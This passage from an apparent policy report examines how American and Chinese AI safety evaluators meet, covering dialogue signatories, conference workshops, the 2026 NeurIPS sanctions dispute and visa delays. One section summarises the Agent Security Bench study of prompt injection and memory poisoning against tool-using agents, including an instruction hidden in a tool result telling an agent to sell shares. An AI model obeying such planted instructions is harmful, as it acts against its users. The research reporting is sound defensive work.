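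| Signatories of the Shanghai dialogue, 2025 | 14 of 32 are on the Singapore list of 2026 |
| Singapore steering committee | 8 of 14 had signed an IDAIS statement |
| Everyone else on the Singapore list | 9 of 101 had signed an IDAIS statement |
| Named speakers and moderators in Seoul | 5 of 26 are on the Singapore list |

The leading participants in these meetings overlap. More than half of the steering committee in Singapore had signed an IDAIS statement, compared with about 9% of the other people on the list. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, signed all four IDAIS statements from 2023 to 2025, contributed in Singapore and spoke in Seoul. All four main speakers at CnAISDA's closed-door evening in July had also contributed to the Singapore document.

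The London statement and the Singapore exchange came a month apart and involved the same four founders, so together they deserve less weight than two independent judgments would. Senior scientists also rarely run the tests themselves, so they are unlikely to know why a particular test run failed.

The organisers can answer that trust takes several meetings to build. A tester who has already met someone doesn't have to introduce themselves and explain why they are asking about weapons. The Safe AI Forum also keeps in touch between dialogues. In March 2026 its staff visited Yao's college at Tsinghua and helped organise a workshop of nearly twenty people at Fudan, where one session covered how the United States and China could verify each other's claims about frontier AI. CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) reports a preliminary consensus there on follow-up actions but doesn't specify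 them.

Continuity seems most useful among prominent scientists such as Yao and Bengio, whom officials are more likely to receive than an engineer they have never heard of. A committee that changed completely every year would also find it hard to update its own document. Continuity matters less among the testers, where new people bring new methods. Of the 32 signatories at the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, 11 were new, and five of those went on to contribute in Singapore.

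The Seoul meeting did more to bring in new people. None of its three speakers from Chinese institutions is on the Singapore list or any of the first four IDAIS lists. The location probably helped, because researchers already presenting papers at ICML could attend without a separate trip.

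## Safety evaluation workshops at machine-learning conferences

FAR.AI ran its Seoul workshop alongside ICML, but the large conferences also choose workshops for their own programmes. These are the most open meetings for American and Chinese evaluators, because anyone can submit a paper and many workshops hide authors' names from reviewers. A tester doesn't need contacts at a Chinese institute or a seat on a steering committee to take part. NeurIPS has 102 workshops planned for its December 2026 conference, which is due to take place in Sydney, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris.

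### From a proposal to a poster

A few researchers start a workshop by submitting a short proposal. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) allowed three pages on the topic and programme and two on the organisers, with a deadline of 6 June. The organisers had to say why the field needed the workshop now, which speakers had agreed to come, how many people they expected and which of the three cities they preferred.

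NeurIPS (2026) then invited 1,021 volunteer reviewers, recruited 353 and gave each proposal to at least two of them. The workshop chairs made the final choice, considering the balance between research areas as well as the reviewers' scores. A good proposal on evaluation could therefore be rejected because the chairs had already chosen one or two on similar topics. They accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, or about 22%.

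The criteria for selecting workshops include the diversity of the team and speakers, including by geography and institution, and the chairs discourage teams from a single institution. This gives an American team a reason to look for a partner in China, although a partner in Europe or Canada would also help. Organising a workshop together probably creates closer contact than anything else described here, because the team spends at least six months agreeing on the topic, finding reviewers and settling disputes over borderline papers.

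Organisers can't give talks at their own NeurIPS workshop or submit papers to it, and neither can their doctoral students. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory who helped organise an evaluation workshop would have to present their latest test results elsewhere. Someone with a strong new benchmark may well prefer to submit it and let others organise the workshop.

Once the chairs have accepted a workshop, its organisers publish a call for papers and look for reviewers. For NeurIPS workshops, Zamzmi and colleagues ask for three reviews per paper and no more than three papers per reviewer. The first Agents in the Wild workshop, held at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, received 235 submissions, according to ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* (2026). Under the NeurIPS standard, it would have needed 705 reviews from at least 235 people. Its eight organisers were unlikely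 to know that many specialists, and they advertised publicly for reviewers and planned awards for the best ones (ICLR, *The Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, 2026).

Double-blind peer review lets US and Chinese researchers improve each other's evaluation methods, but it doesn't help them get to know each other. Under the double-blind rules of Agents in the Wild, a reviewer in Hangzhou could tell a team at Stanford that its scoring rule is too generous, and the team could fix the rule, without either side learning who the other was.

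People meet at the posters, where authors stand beside a printed summary of their paper. The Rio programme set aside two hours for this, in two sessions, and four hours for eight invited talks. Two hours is enough time to visit about twelve posters for ten minutes each. Zamzmi and colleagues complain that past workshops had too many invited speakers and too little discussion, and the Rio schedule seems to support this.

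Recordings can make up for some missed talks. ICLR posted a video of the day's first invited talk, Liu's *From LLMs to Agents* (2026), on the difficulties of evaluating agents. A recording is less useful for learning what went wrong in the tests that the speaker left out.

NeurIPS workshops are meant for work in progress and exclude papers that have already appeared at machine-learning conferences. Benchmark developers can therefore get feedback before other laboratories start reporting scores on their tasks. For example, if a visitor notices that the file names in 10 of a benchmark's 40 tasks give away the answer, the developers can still fix those tasks. Workshop papers also do not appear in the conference proceedings, so the developers can publish the corrected version later.

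Invited speakers at NeurIPS workshops must come in person. Organisers may allow at most one hour of remote presentations, and only in unforeseen emergencies. If the chairs enforce this rule, a workshop's programme is much better evidence of who attended in person than a WAIC speaker list, because it is often unclear who appeared at WAIC by video.

### Two evaluation workshops in Sydney

Trustworthy AI Evaluation (TAI-Eval) focuses more on the tests than on the models. According to NeurIPS's *Can We Trust AI Evaluation?*, the organisers ask when evaluation results are strong enough to guide a deployment decision. Developers who use yellow and red lines face the same question whenever a model scores close to a line.

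The first topic in the call for papers is uncertainty, meaning how much a score changes when the tester changes the prompt, the metric or the random seed (the number that starts off a program's random choices). This would matter a great deal in a joint test. On 40 tasks, for example, scores of 20% and 35% differ by only six tasks. That gap may be mostly luck if one team's result varies by five tasks from run to run, so each team should run its own test several more times before they argue about their methods.

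The fuller list in ACTION's *Can We Trust AI Evaluation?* (2026) includes several other topics that bear on comparisons between the two countries. (ACTION is an American research institute for AI and cybersecurity.) One is black-box auditing, or testing a system without access to its parameters or training data. Chinese testers lack this access to the leading American models. Another is whether benchmarks neglect some domains, such as non-Western cultural contexts. For example, a team in Beijing could show that a safety benchmark translated from English omits slang that Chinese users would type.

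The organisers also want papers on how reliable experts, crowds and AI models are as judges. Andrew Yao's team at Tsinghua, which works on automating the evaluation of frontier models, could contribute to that discussion and learn from it.

The other workshop is the third Agents in the Wild, which covers the safety and security of agents with external tools and lasting memory. *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild* (NeurIPS) argues that existing safeguards were not built for such systems. A chatbot loses a malicious instruction when the conversation ends, but an agent with a memory may store it and follow it a week later. Testers have to run the agent over several sessions to catch this, but most simple benchmarks stop after one.

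### Who organises and who speaks

Such a workshop can draw heavily on people at US institutions, as the two earlier editions of Agents in the Wild did. The table counts people by the country of the institution they list.

| Edition | Organisers | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, Rio de Janeiro, April 2026 | 8 United States | 7 United States, 1 Canada |
| ICML, Seoul, July 2026 (as announced by May) | 8 United States | 3 United States, 1 Canada, 4 places still open |

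One of the seven American speakers in Rio listed both Google DeepMind and AG2 as affiliations. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the speaker is counted here as American because AG2 is a US project. Seven of the eight Rio organisers came from two University of California campuses. Anyone could have filled the four open places in Seoul.

*Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), another ICLR workshop with safety among its themes, had five invited speakers from American universities and one from Cambridge. ACTION reports that Bin Yu, a statistician at Berkeley, will be on the panel at TAI-Eval in Sydney.

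Only three of the Rio organisers were also on the Seoul team, so these lists are a poor guide to who will run the Sydney edition. NeurIPS also expects a workshop series to bring in new organisers.

No Chinese institutions appear on the Rio list, although they are prominent at the conference. Mainland China and Hong Kong contributed to more than half of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026, according to PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions*. That text is a language model's summary of a South China Morning Post report, so the figure is somewhat uncertain. If eight speakers were drawn at random from a field that was half Chinese, none would be Chinese in about one draw in 256.

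Organisers invite people whose work they know and who they think can travel, and NeurIPS's reviewers found it hard to support proposals with no confirmed speakers. A cautious organiser will therefore ask a nearby colleague before a stranger who may not get a visa. As a result, a Chinese tester is more likely to enter such a workshop with a submitted paper than with an invitation, even if the organisers have no hostility to China.

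Blind review lets a team unknown to the organisers compete on the same terms as people they know. Agents in the Wild also accepted four-page papers, to attract people who don't regularly attend conferences. A tester at CAICT, for example, could describe one failed attack and one odd result in four pages without releasing a whole benchmark.

The lists also understate existing contact. Dawn Song of Berkeley, an organiser in Rio and a speaker in Seoul, had shared a panel in Shanghai with Shao Jing of Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2024 and sat on the Singapore steering committee with Zhou Bowen. She would know whom to ask if a workshop wanted a speaker from that laboratory. The counts record only where people work, so they don't show who studied in China or still has collaborators there.

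### What a share of papers shows

China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. The Wire China reported these findings from an analysis by AI World, a tool that maps AI research. The Association for Computing Machinery, a publisher based in New York, sees a similar trend across computer science. Of the 40,000 articles it published in 2025, 40% had a corresponding author (the person who answers questions about a paper) in China, double the 2020 level.

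These figures don't all measure the same thing. In a set of ten papers, four might be by Chinese teams, three by American teams, two by joint Chinese-American teams and one by a British team. If a paper counts for every country with at least one author on it, China has 60% and the United States 50%, which total more than 100%. If each joint paper counts as half for each country, the figures are 50% and 40%. If papers are counted by corresponding author, the figures depend on which country that author is from on each joint paper. "Over half" of ICLR's papers is therefore compatible with a large American share.

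A large share of papers can come with a small delegation. A team of ten authors may send only one person to the conference, possibly a member based in the United States. NeurIPS also sells a virtual-only pass, so some people who register may not attend in person. Counting Chinese attendance would require the organisers to publish registrations by country of employer, and preferably the number of badges collected at the door.

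Attendance figures would not show how much US and Chinese researchers talk to each other. Most papers at these conferences have nothing to do with safety evaluation, so a large group from China might include only a few people who test models for dangerous capabilities. Those few might spend the week with former classmates, as people from any country do at a large conference. A record of who wrote to whom afterwards would settle the question, but nobody collects one.

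The papers accepted for 2026 may also differ from those of 2025, because Chinese scientific bodies called in March for a boycott of NeurIPS.

### Papers with authors on both sides

Co-authorship is better evidence of contact, since people who write a paper together have to agree on its method, but it has become less common. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that AI collaboration between China and the United States peaked in 2019. The Wire China quotes her as saying that two clusters are forming, one centred on each country.

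Mengye Ren of New York University, NeurIPS's communications chair in 2025, told the same magazine that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. He said people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. His impression deserves some weight because he works in the field and helped run the conference, but joint papers on evaluation exist.

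Hanrong Zhang of Zhejiang University and colleagues there and at Rutgers University in New Jersey published *Agent Security Bench* at ICLR in 2025. They built ten agents for settings such as finance, online shopping and autonomous driving, assembled more than 400 tools, and attacked the agents in several ways. In a prompt injection, the attacker slips an instruction into the user's request or into text that a tool returns. For example, an agent that looks up a share price might find an instruction to sell everything in the result. In memory poisoning, the attacker plants a false record in the notes that the agent consults when it plans a task.

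Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks on agents based on 13 language models, and counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. Combining several attacks worked best, with an average success rate of about 84%, while memory poisoning alone worked much less often. The researchers also tried 11 defences, which gave only limited protection.

Some products might resist such an attack despite the 84% average, since a company might add its own filters or require a person to approve each sale. But the rule leaves little room for argument about what counts as a success, so this is a good kind of test for two countries to share. Teams in Shanghai and California that disagreed about the result could check the log to see which tool the agent had called.

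*AgentBench*, from ICLR 2024, is an older example and tests capability more than safety. Xiao Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, Ohio State University and Berkeley tested more than 25 models in eight environments, including a command line, a database, a shopping site and a card game. GPT-4 did best in six of the eight, and the open models of the time were far behind the leading commercial ones. The typical failures were poor long-term reasoning, bad decisions and not following instructions.

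That ranking is out of date, but the design is less dated. The command-line tasks have the same basic form as a cybersecurity test, so a safety tester could reuse most of the setup and replace the harmless goals with harmful ones.

Neither paper shows that its authors met at a conference. Joint papers often begin when a student changes universities and keeps working with their former supervisor. Conferences may matter more once a joint paper is written, when a stranger reads the poster and asks for the code. Evaluators with a complete benchmark can also skip the workshops and submit it to the evaluations and datasets track at the main NeurIPS conference.

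### Three cities, three audiences

The main site in Sydney is due to run from 6 to 12 December and the satellites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December, according to NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* (2026). Sydney has 48 workshops, Paris 28 and Atlanta 26. All but a few are in their organisers' first-choice city, so the distribution of topics between the cities mostly reflects the organisers' preferences and which proposals were accepted.

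Holding the conference at several sites lets some researchers attend without applying for a visa. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university can go to Atlanta without leaving the United States and risking trouble getting back in. A researcher in Berlin can take a train to Paris. A Chinese citizen living in Beijing benefits less, because Australia, France and the United States all require a visa, but can still choose the country that seems most likely to grant one in time.

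But the same choice also separates people who would otherwise have met. The student in Atlanta will not meet her former classmates from Beijing if they go to Sydney. The workshops on evaluation are also split among the cities. According to the list NeurIPS published, Sydney has a workshop on verifying agents in addition to TAI-Eval and Agents in the Wild. Atlanta has one on whether to trust AI judges and another on evaluating interactive agents, and Paris has workshops on language model security and on simulated users for testing models. Someone who studies AI judges could reasonably want to attend both TAI-Eval and the Atlanta workshop on the subject.

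A researcher could almost attend both TAI-Eval in Sydney, on 11 or 12 December, and the Atlanta workshops on 12 and 13 December. Sydney is 16 hours ahead, so a traveller who left on the morning of the 12th could land in Atlanta on the same date. But each site needs its own ticket, according to the NeurIPS session list, and few employers would pay for both tickets and the flight.

Some invented numbers give an idea of how much a split can cost. If 100 American and 100 Chinese evaluators all came to one city, there would be 10,000 possible pairs with one person from each side. Now suppose that they spread out like this:

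| City | American | Chinese | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 20 | 70 | 1,400 |
| Atlanta | 65 | 5 | 325 |
| Paris | 15 | 25 | 375 |

Although everyone attends, the total is 2,100 pairs, about a fifth of what a single site would allow. A single site would give slightly more than 2,100 pairs even if only 46 people from each group attended. If attendance were spread more evenly, with a third of each group going to each city, about a third of the pairs would remain.

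The comparison is different for the student who can't risk leaving the United States. Without Atlanta, she would meet nobody in person, and one of the five Chinese evaluators there might be someone whose test she has been trying to repeat.

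## The 2026 NeurIPS sanctions clause and the Chinese boycott

In March 2026, NeurIPS announced that it could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions for that year's conference in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, and NeurIPS apologised and narrowed the rule within four days. The penalties that Chinese bodies had already announced did not end as quickly.

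### From the handbook to the apology

NeurIPS published the handbook for its main track on 23 March. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a personal analysis posted five days later, preserves the original wording. The NeurIPS Foundation wrote that US law prohibited it from providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions". The text linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions.

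The China Computer Federation (CCF) responded on 25 March. It urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or do reviewing or other work for it, Global Times reported. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences.

On 26 March the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott and announced plans to remove NeurIPS from its own list. The China Society of Image and Graphics objected to the clause. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of introducing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (quoted in Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

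Some people outside China also withdrew. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review for NeurIPS, although she had no ties to any listed institution or sanctioned country, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

On Friday 27 March, CAST followed its criticism with funding restrictions. Yicai Global (2026) reported that CAST had stopped taking applications to fund travel to NeurIPS and would not count the conference's 2026 papers as representative work in applications for its projects. NeurIPS reversed its policy soon afterwards, according to Baptista of Reuters.

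The order of events does not show that CAST caused the reversal, since the CCF's boycott was already two days old and NeurIPS had posted a vaguer response on 26 March. The pressure probably explains why NeurIPS changed the rule so quickly, but even without a boycott, the foundation would have had good reason to correct a rule stricter than the law.

### What the law forbids

The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) carries the heaviest US sanctions. The government freezes the listed parties' US assets and bars Americans from dealing with those parties, which includes providing them with services. An American foundation must obey this ban wherever it holds its conference, including in Sydney.

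OFAC's search tool also finds companies under much lighter restrictions, such as those on the NS-CMIC list, which covers Chinese military-industrial companies that are not SDNs. Americans may not trade these companies' public securities, but this restriction does not apply to reviewing their papers. The tool does not search the Commerce Department's separate Entity List, which restricts exports.

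Huawei's case shows how much the choice of list matters. *The Urge to Merge* (Goujon, Bouchaud and Qi, 2024), a comparison of US lists for the research firm Rhodium Group, cites Huawei as a company on both the NS-CMIC list and the Entity List. It is not on the SDN list. Suppose a Huawei engineer submits a paper on testing AI agents. Under the rule of 23 March, the organisers would find Huawei in their search and reject the paper unread. Under the revised rule, they would check only the SDN list and send the paper to reviewers.

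The table compares Huawei with BAAI and with a Chinese police authority that Goujon and colleagues give as an example of an SDN.

| Institution | US list | Rule of 23 March | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | NS-CMIC list and Entity List | Excluded | Eligible |
| BAAI | Entity List | Probably eligible, but unclear | Eligible |
| Xinjiang Public Security Bureau | SDN list | Excluded | Excluded |

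BAAI's position was unclear because the original text mentioned "trade restrictions" as well as sanctions. A cautious organiser could have taken that phrase to include the Entity List.

In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) explained that the link led to a tool covering far more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The link was only part of the problem, because the original sentence did not mention SDNs, and "sanctioned institutions" could have been read broadly even with the right link. NeurIPS also rewrote the sentence.

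The new text, on NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, excludes SDNs and anyone the organisers reasonably believe "represents or is affiliated with an SDN". It states that NeurIPS will consider papers from institutions categorised as "Non-SDN". OFAC uses that label for parties on its less restrictive lists, such as Huawei, rather than for everyone who is not an SDN. The page also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department, even though NeurIPS had just corrected the text.

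"Affiliated" is still vague. It clearly covers a professor employed by an SDN, but it is less clear whether it covers a student who once spent a summer there or a co-author in California who has never visited.

The ban on reviewing SDNs' papers is less certain than the clause suggests. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, no court has ruled directly on whether peer review is a prohibited service. The law exempts "informational materials", which should protect a finished paper. But reviewers tell authors what to fix before publication, which looks more like a service.

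OFAC has been lenient in related cases. In 2004 it reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. In a 2024 settlement, it accepted that sanctioned people could speak at public conferences under narrow conditions. Neither decision clearly covers a paper from an SDN. Yasser Roudi of King's College London suggested to The Transmitter that NeurIPS could have told people whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

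### The IEEE dispute of 2019

Chinese computer scientists had won a similar dispute in 2019. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List that year, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large US-based society and publisher, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. The CCF protested then too. IEEE backed down after strong opposition from Chinese academics, as AFP reported in *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, published by The Star.

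IEEE had more legal certainty in 2019 because the Commerce Department itself clarified that its export rules did not restrict peer review. OFAC gave no such clarification in the days after the NeurIPS dispute, so the foundation had to rely on its lawyers' reading of the law.

NeurIPS also has no control over who is on the SDN list. Goujon and colleagues considered a scenario in which Washington imposed full blocking sanctions on companies such as Huawei. The revised clause would then exclude Huawei, even if NeurIPS left the wording unchanged.

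ICLR reportedly enforced a ban of this kind weeks after the NeurIPS apology. According to Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions*, which relies on a social-media post, on 18 April the chairs rejected a paper they had accepted for a talk in January, because it came from a Russian institute on the SDN list. The authors had reportedly named the institute on a public preprint but not in the anonymous submission, so the reviewers could not have known. An author in China whose employer became an SDN could lose a paper in the same way, after months of review.

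### What the figure of 873 counts

News reports gave very different impressions of how many Chinese institutions the clause affected. The Wire China wrote of dozens of Chinese entities in the linked database, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Global Times and Tang both put the number of Chinese entities on the SDN list at 873, but neither explained who had counted them or how.

The figure is hard to reconcile with earlier counts. Goujon and colleagues found 427 Chinese entities on the SDN list on 1 July 2024, so the number would have had to double in 21 months. That is possible, but the later count may also have included individuals, ships or foreign companies with an address in China.

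Even if 873 is right, it does not measure the effect of the mistake, because both the original and revised rules exclude SDNs. The correction helped companies on OFAC's less restrictive lists, and one of these, the NS-CMIC list, had only 68 Chinese entities in July 2024. "Dozens" therefore describes the error much better than 873. The number of researchers affected could still be large, because one company on the list may employ thousands.

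Some coverage made the confusion worse. Global Times quoted the SDN wording as if it came from the original handbook, which would have left NeurIPS with little to correct. Yicai Global referred to the "entity list", which the Commerce Department maintains. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) said that Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC were on the SDN list. A Huawei researcher who read that digest after the apology would have wrongly concluded that the ban still applied.

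### What CAST's measures cost a researcher

As its first measure, CAST stopped accepting applications to fund attendance at NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to international ones that in its view respect Chinese scholars' rights. Doctoral students who relied on CAST may be unable to travel to Sydney even with an accepted paper, while professors with large grants can pay for the trip from other funds.

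Applicants for research projects in China often submit a short list of their best papers, called representative works. Under the second measure, CAST will not accept NeurIPS 2026 papers on that list for projects it funds. A senior researcher with twenty good papers can choose others, but someone who finished a doctorate last year may have only two, and losing one would badly weaken the application. The measure is therefore hardest on early-career researchers, who have the least influence over either NeurIPS or CAST.

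Both measures are narrower than some reports suggested. AFP wrote that the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) would no longer recognise papers accepted by NeurIPS this year, but CAST's *Statement* (2026) limits the exclusion to CAST's own projects. The exclusion does not cover earlier NeurIPS papers, other funders' grants or university promotions, though a cautious university might follow CAST's example.

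CAST still recognises the papers' academic influence, provided the relevant national society evaluates them fairly. For much of AI, that society would presumably be the CCF, which had told people not to submit. A researcher who wanted to use this exception might therefore need a favourable judgment from the CCF.

The CCF's threat to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue could have hurt researchers more in the long run than CAST's measures, which apply only to 2026. The catalogue ranks conferences A, B or C, and many Chinese computing departments use these ranks to decide who may graduate or be promoted. Removal would have reduced the value of NeurIPS papers every year.

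The boycott's effect on researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities depends largely on where at NeurIPS they present. A benchmark paper in the main conference could be the best thing on a young researcher's application, but a workshop paper rarely would be, because it does not appear in the proceedings. Someone with a poster at one of the evaluation workshops in Sydney would probably miss the travel money more than the credit for the paper.

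### Legal duty or political exclusion

In NeurIPS's defence, a foundation in California can't choose which US laws to obey. It called the clause an error and said its corrected policy was consistent with its own past practice and with the policies of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery. Baptista's report supports the claim about past practice, saying that earlier restrictions had covered only SDNs. A mistake seems more likely than a deliberate attempt to exclude Huawei, because the foundation gained nothing from the broader rule and withdrew it within days.

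The Chinese societies objected to more than the wrong link. The CCF argued that barring any institution politicises academic exchange, and it asked NeurIPS to restore equal rights to all institutions, which the revised clause does not do. The SDN list, which news reports often describe as one for terrorists and drug traffickers, also includes Chinese state bodies such as the Xinjiang police, so a US Treasury decision about one of these bodies automatically applies to an international conference.

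China also has little say in how the foundation responds. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* notes that nobody on the foundation's public 2025 board list worked at a mainland Chinese institution, although China is one of the largest sources of NeurIPS papers. A Chinese board member could not have waived US law, but might have noticed before the handbook came out that the rule would exclude Huawei.

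Moving the foundation to another country, as some researchers proposed, would only partly solve the problem, because American reviewers and organisers would still have to obey US sanctions. A foundation in Switzerland, for example, could accept a paper from an SDN, but it would have to keep Americans from handling the paper.

The Chinese case is weaker on the penalties. CAST announced them before NeurIPS corrected the rule, when they made sense as pressure. Once Huawei could submit again, they mainly punished Chinese researchers for publishing at a conference that was open to them. CAST might reply that NeurIPS could broaden the rule again, and that lifting the penalties immediately would make CAST's next threat less credible.

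Researchers had to decide quickly whether to submit, because full papers were due on 6 May, less than six weeks after the apology. One researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he was still unsure, because his co-authors worked in different regions and for different kinds of employers. The decision is especially awkward for joint papers. If a student in Hangzhou and a professor at Berkeley write a paper together, submitting it to NeurIPS may help the professor and do little for the student, but withholding it sets them both back months.

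Another scientist, a former NeurIPS area chair (who oversees the review of a group of papers), said many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" in China and damage their careers. No CAST or CCF rule goes that far, but a researcher deciding in April could not know how a promotion committee would view the paper two years later.

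### After the apology

The Wire China reported in mid-April that CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS 2026 papers. CAST and other national bodies had also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how to make those conferences more competitive. There is no public sign that CAST has since withdrawn its measures.

It is unclear whether the CCF carried out its threat, since it has not publicly announced that it removed NeurIPS or ended its boycott. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University staff page, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* ("International conferences recommended by the CCF: software engineering and AI"), lists NeurIPS in rank A and gives its May 2026 deadline. This is weak evidence that NeurIPS kept its rank, because the page is undated and its ranking may predate the dispute.

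The Wire China reported that several Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the conference's reviews. Caixin Global's digest names two Tencent researchers who declined senior roles, and Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who declined to review for the first time since 2020. The digest is wrong about Huawei, so these names need confirmation from another source.

Others stayed on the organising committee. In the autumn, the NeurIPS website still listed Yisen Wang of Peking University as a tutorial chair and someone from the Chinese company Ant Group as a chair of the evaluations and datasets track. That track accepts new benchmarks, so at least one Chinese employer was evidently still represented in the part of the conference closest to safety evaluation, despite the boycott.

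A large withdrawal of reviewers could have overloaded those who remained, but the CCF also asked people to withhold papers, which would have reduced the number of reviews needed. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290. The track had just over 20,000 reviewers, so if each paper needed four reviews, each reviewer would have had to write about 4.3. If a fifth of the reviewers had left, that figure would have risen to about 5.4 with the same number of submissions, or stayed at 4.3 if submissions had also fallen by a fifth.

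The effect on Chinese participation is unknown. NeurIPS has not published 2026 submissions, acceptances or reviewer withdrawals by country. It had a waiting list for Sydney and Atlanta in the autumn, so the conference was not short of visitors overall, but this doesn't show how many were coming from China.

China's large share of papers at ICLR 2026 can't show the boycott's effect, because researchers submitted those papers in 2025, before the dispute. ICML's 28 January deadline was also too early. The NeurIPS 2026 proceedings will be more useful, since anyone can count the authors at mainland institutions and compare the number with 2025. But fewer Chinese papers could mean that fewer people submitted or that reviewers accepted a smaller proportion, and only the submission figures would distinguish the two.

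US funding rules may also affect joint papers. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation issued a letter grouping lists from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and other agencies as "Proscribed Party Lists". According to a compliance page at the University of California, San Francisco, the lists carry different legal restrictions, but federal funders may use any of them to add conditions to research grants. An American evaluator with a federal grant might therefore hesitate to write a paper with a colleague at Huawei, even though NeurIPS would now review it.

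## Visa refusals and delays for Chinese researchers

A Chinese researcher whose paper NeurIPS accepts still needs the US government's permission to come to Atlanta and present it. A consular officer has to approve a visa, which may have to wait for a security check in Washington, and then a border officer at the airport has to let the researcher in.

### From the application to the airport

A doctoral student in Hangzhou who wants to present a paper on testing AI agents at one of the December workshops in Atlanta needs a B-1 visa, which is for short business visits. The State Department's *FACT SHEET* on these visas lists scientific conferences among the permitted purposes. An American host may cover her travel and living expenses but can't pay her a salary.

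To get a US visitor visa, a Chinese researcher applies online, pays a fee and goes to an interview at a US embassy or consulate. Section 214(b) of US immigration law requires the officer to presume that a visitor of any nationality intends to immigrate until they show otherwise. The State Department's *Visa Denials* says applicants can do this by showing strong ties to home, such as a job, a house, family or friends. This is much easier for a professor with a permanent post and two children than for a 26-year-old who rents a room.

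NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* suggests that applicants bring a return ticket, proof of funding and a document showing that they will go back to their studies. CAST has stopped funding trips to NeurIPS, so some students presumably have to find money elsewhere before they can provide proof of funding.

A researcher who doesn't convince the visa officer can't appeal the refusal. She can apply again with a new form, fee and interview, but she should have evidence that her circumstances have changed significantly. A student's circumstances rarely change much in the few weeks before a conference.

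The officer can also refuse the application under section 221(g), either because documents are missing or because the case needs further checks, known as administrative processing. NeurIPS says incomplete applications were a common reason for denial in previous years. Applicants can avoid that problem, but they can't control the further checks. According to the State Department's *Administrative Processing Information*, an application counts as refused during these checks, although the officer may approve it afterwards. The department's online status page now shows such cases as refused, so an applicant may give up on a visa she could still get.

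For a scientist's visa application, the further check may be a security advisory opinion. The consular officer sends the file to the State Department in Washington, which passes it to a security or scientific agency for clearance, according to UCSF's *Administrative Processing for Visa Applications*. An archived edition of the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* says the aims of this screening include preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction and preserving US advantages in militarily critical technologies.

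Visa officers consult a Technology Alert List of sensitive fields when deciding whom to check. A copy of the State Department's *Technology Alert List* (2002) is public and begins with warheads and armour. The current list is secret, as Visaserve's law-firm article *VISAS MANTIS and Implications for Trump's "Extreme Vetting"* points out, so an evaluator can't find out in advance whether her field will trigger a review. A paper on getting AI models to break into computer networks probably would, at least sometimes.

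### How a delay becomes a missed conference

UCSF says a security review typically takes at least 90 days. Harvard International Office's *Administrative Processing FAQ* explains that several government agencies have to review such a case. In the office's experience, scientists from China, Russia and India often need clearances that can take longer than 60 to 90 days. These are university advisers' estimates, and the State Department gives no standard length. Its published waiting times also exclude administrative processing, so an applicant who plans by them may wait months longer than expected.

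The Atlanta workshops are on 12 and 13 December. If a review takes 90 days, the student needs to have her interview by 13 September to get a decision by 12 December. But registration opened only on 3 September (NeurIPS, 2026), and the conference tells applicants to buy a registration before they generate an invitation letter. If she follows those steps, she has ten days to register, submit her application and get an interview.

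She could apply earlier without the letter, which NeurIPS lists as a supporting document, but she would have less proof of her reason for travelling and might not yet know whether the workshop would accept her paper. NeurIPS warns workshop authors that if they wait for acceptance before applying, they will very likely not get a visa decision before the conference. It offers a later cancellation deadline to those who apply early. This protects their registration fee, but the State Department does not refund the visa fee.

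More than a decade ago, the State Department was already advising scientists and people going to scientific conferences to apply for visas at least 90 days ahead, compared with at least 60 days for most travellers. A December workshop could fit this schedule by reviewing papers in the spring, but evaluation results might be out of date by the time of the workshop because AI models change every few months.

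Senior scientists may avoid most visa problems because those who still have a valid multiple-entry visa from an earlier trip don't need another interview. The delays therefore probably affect students and junior engineers most, and they are also more likely to have run the safety tests themselves.

### Student visas and visitor visas

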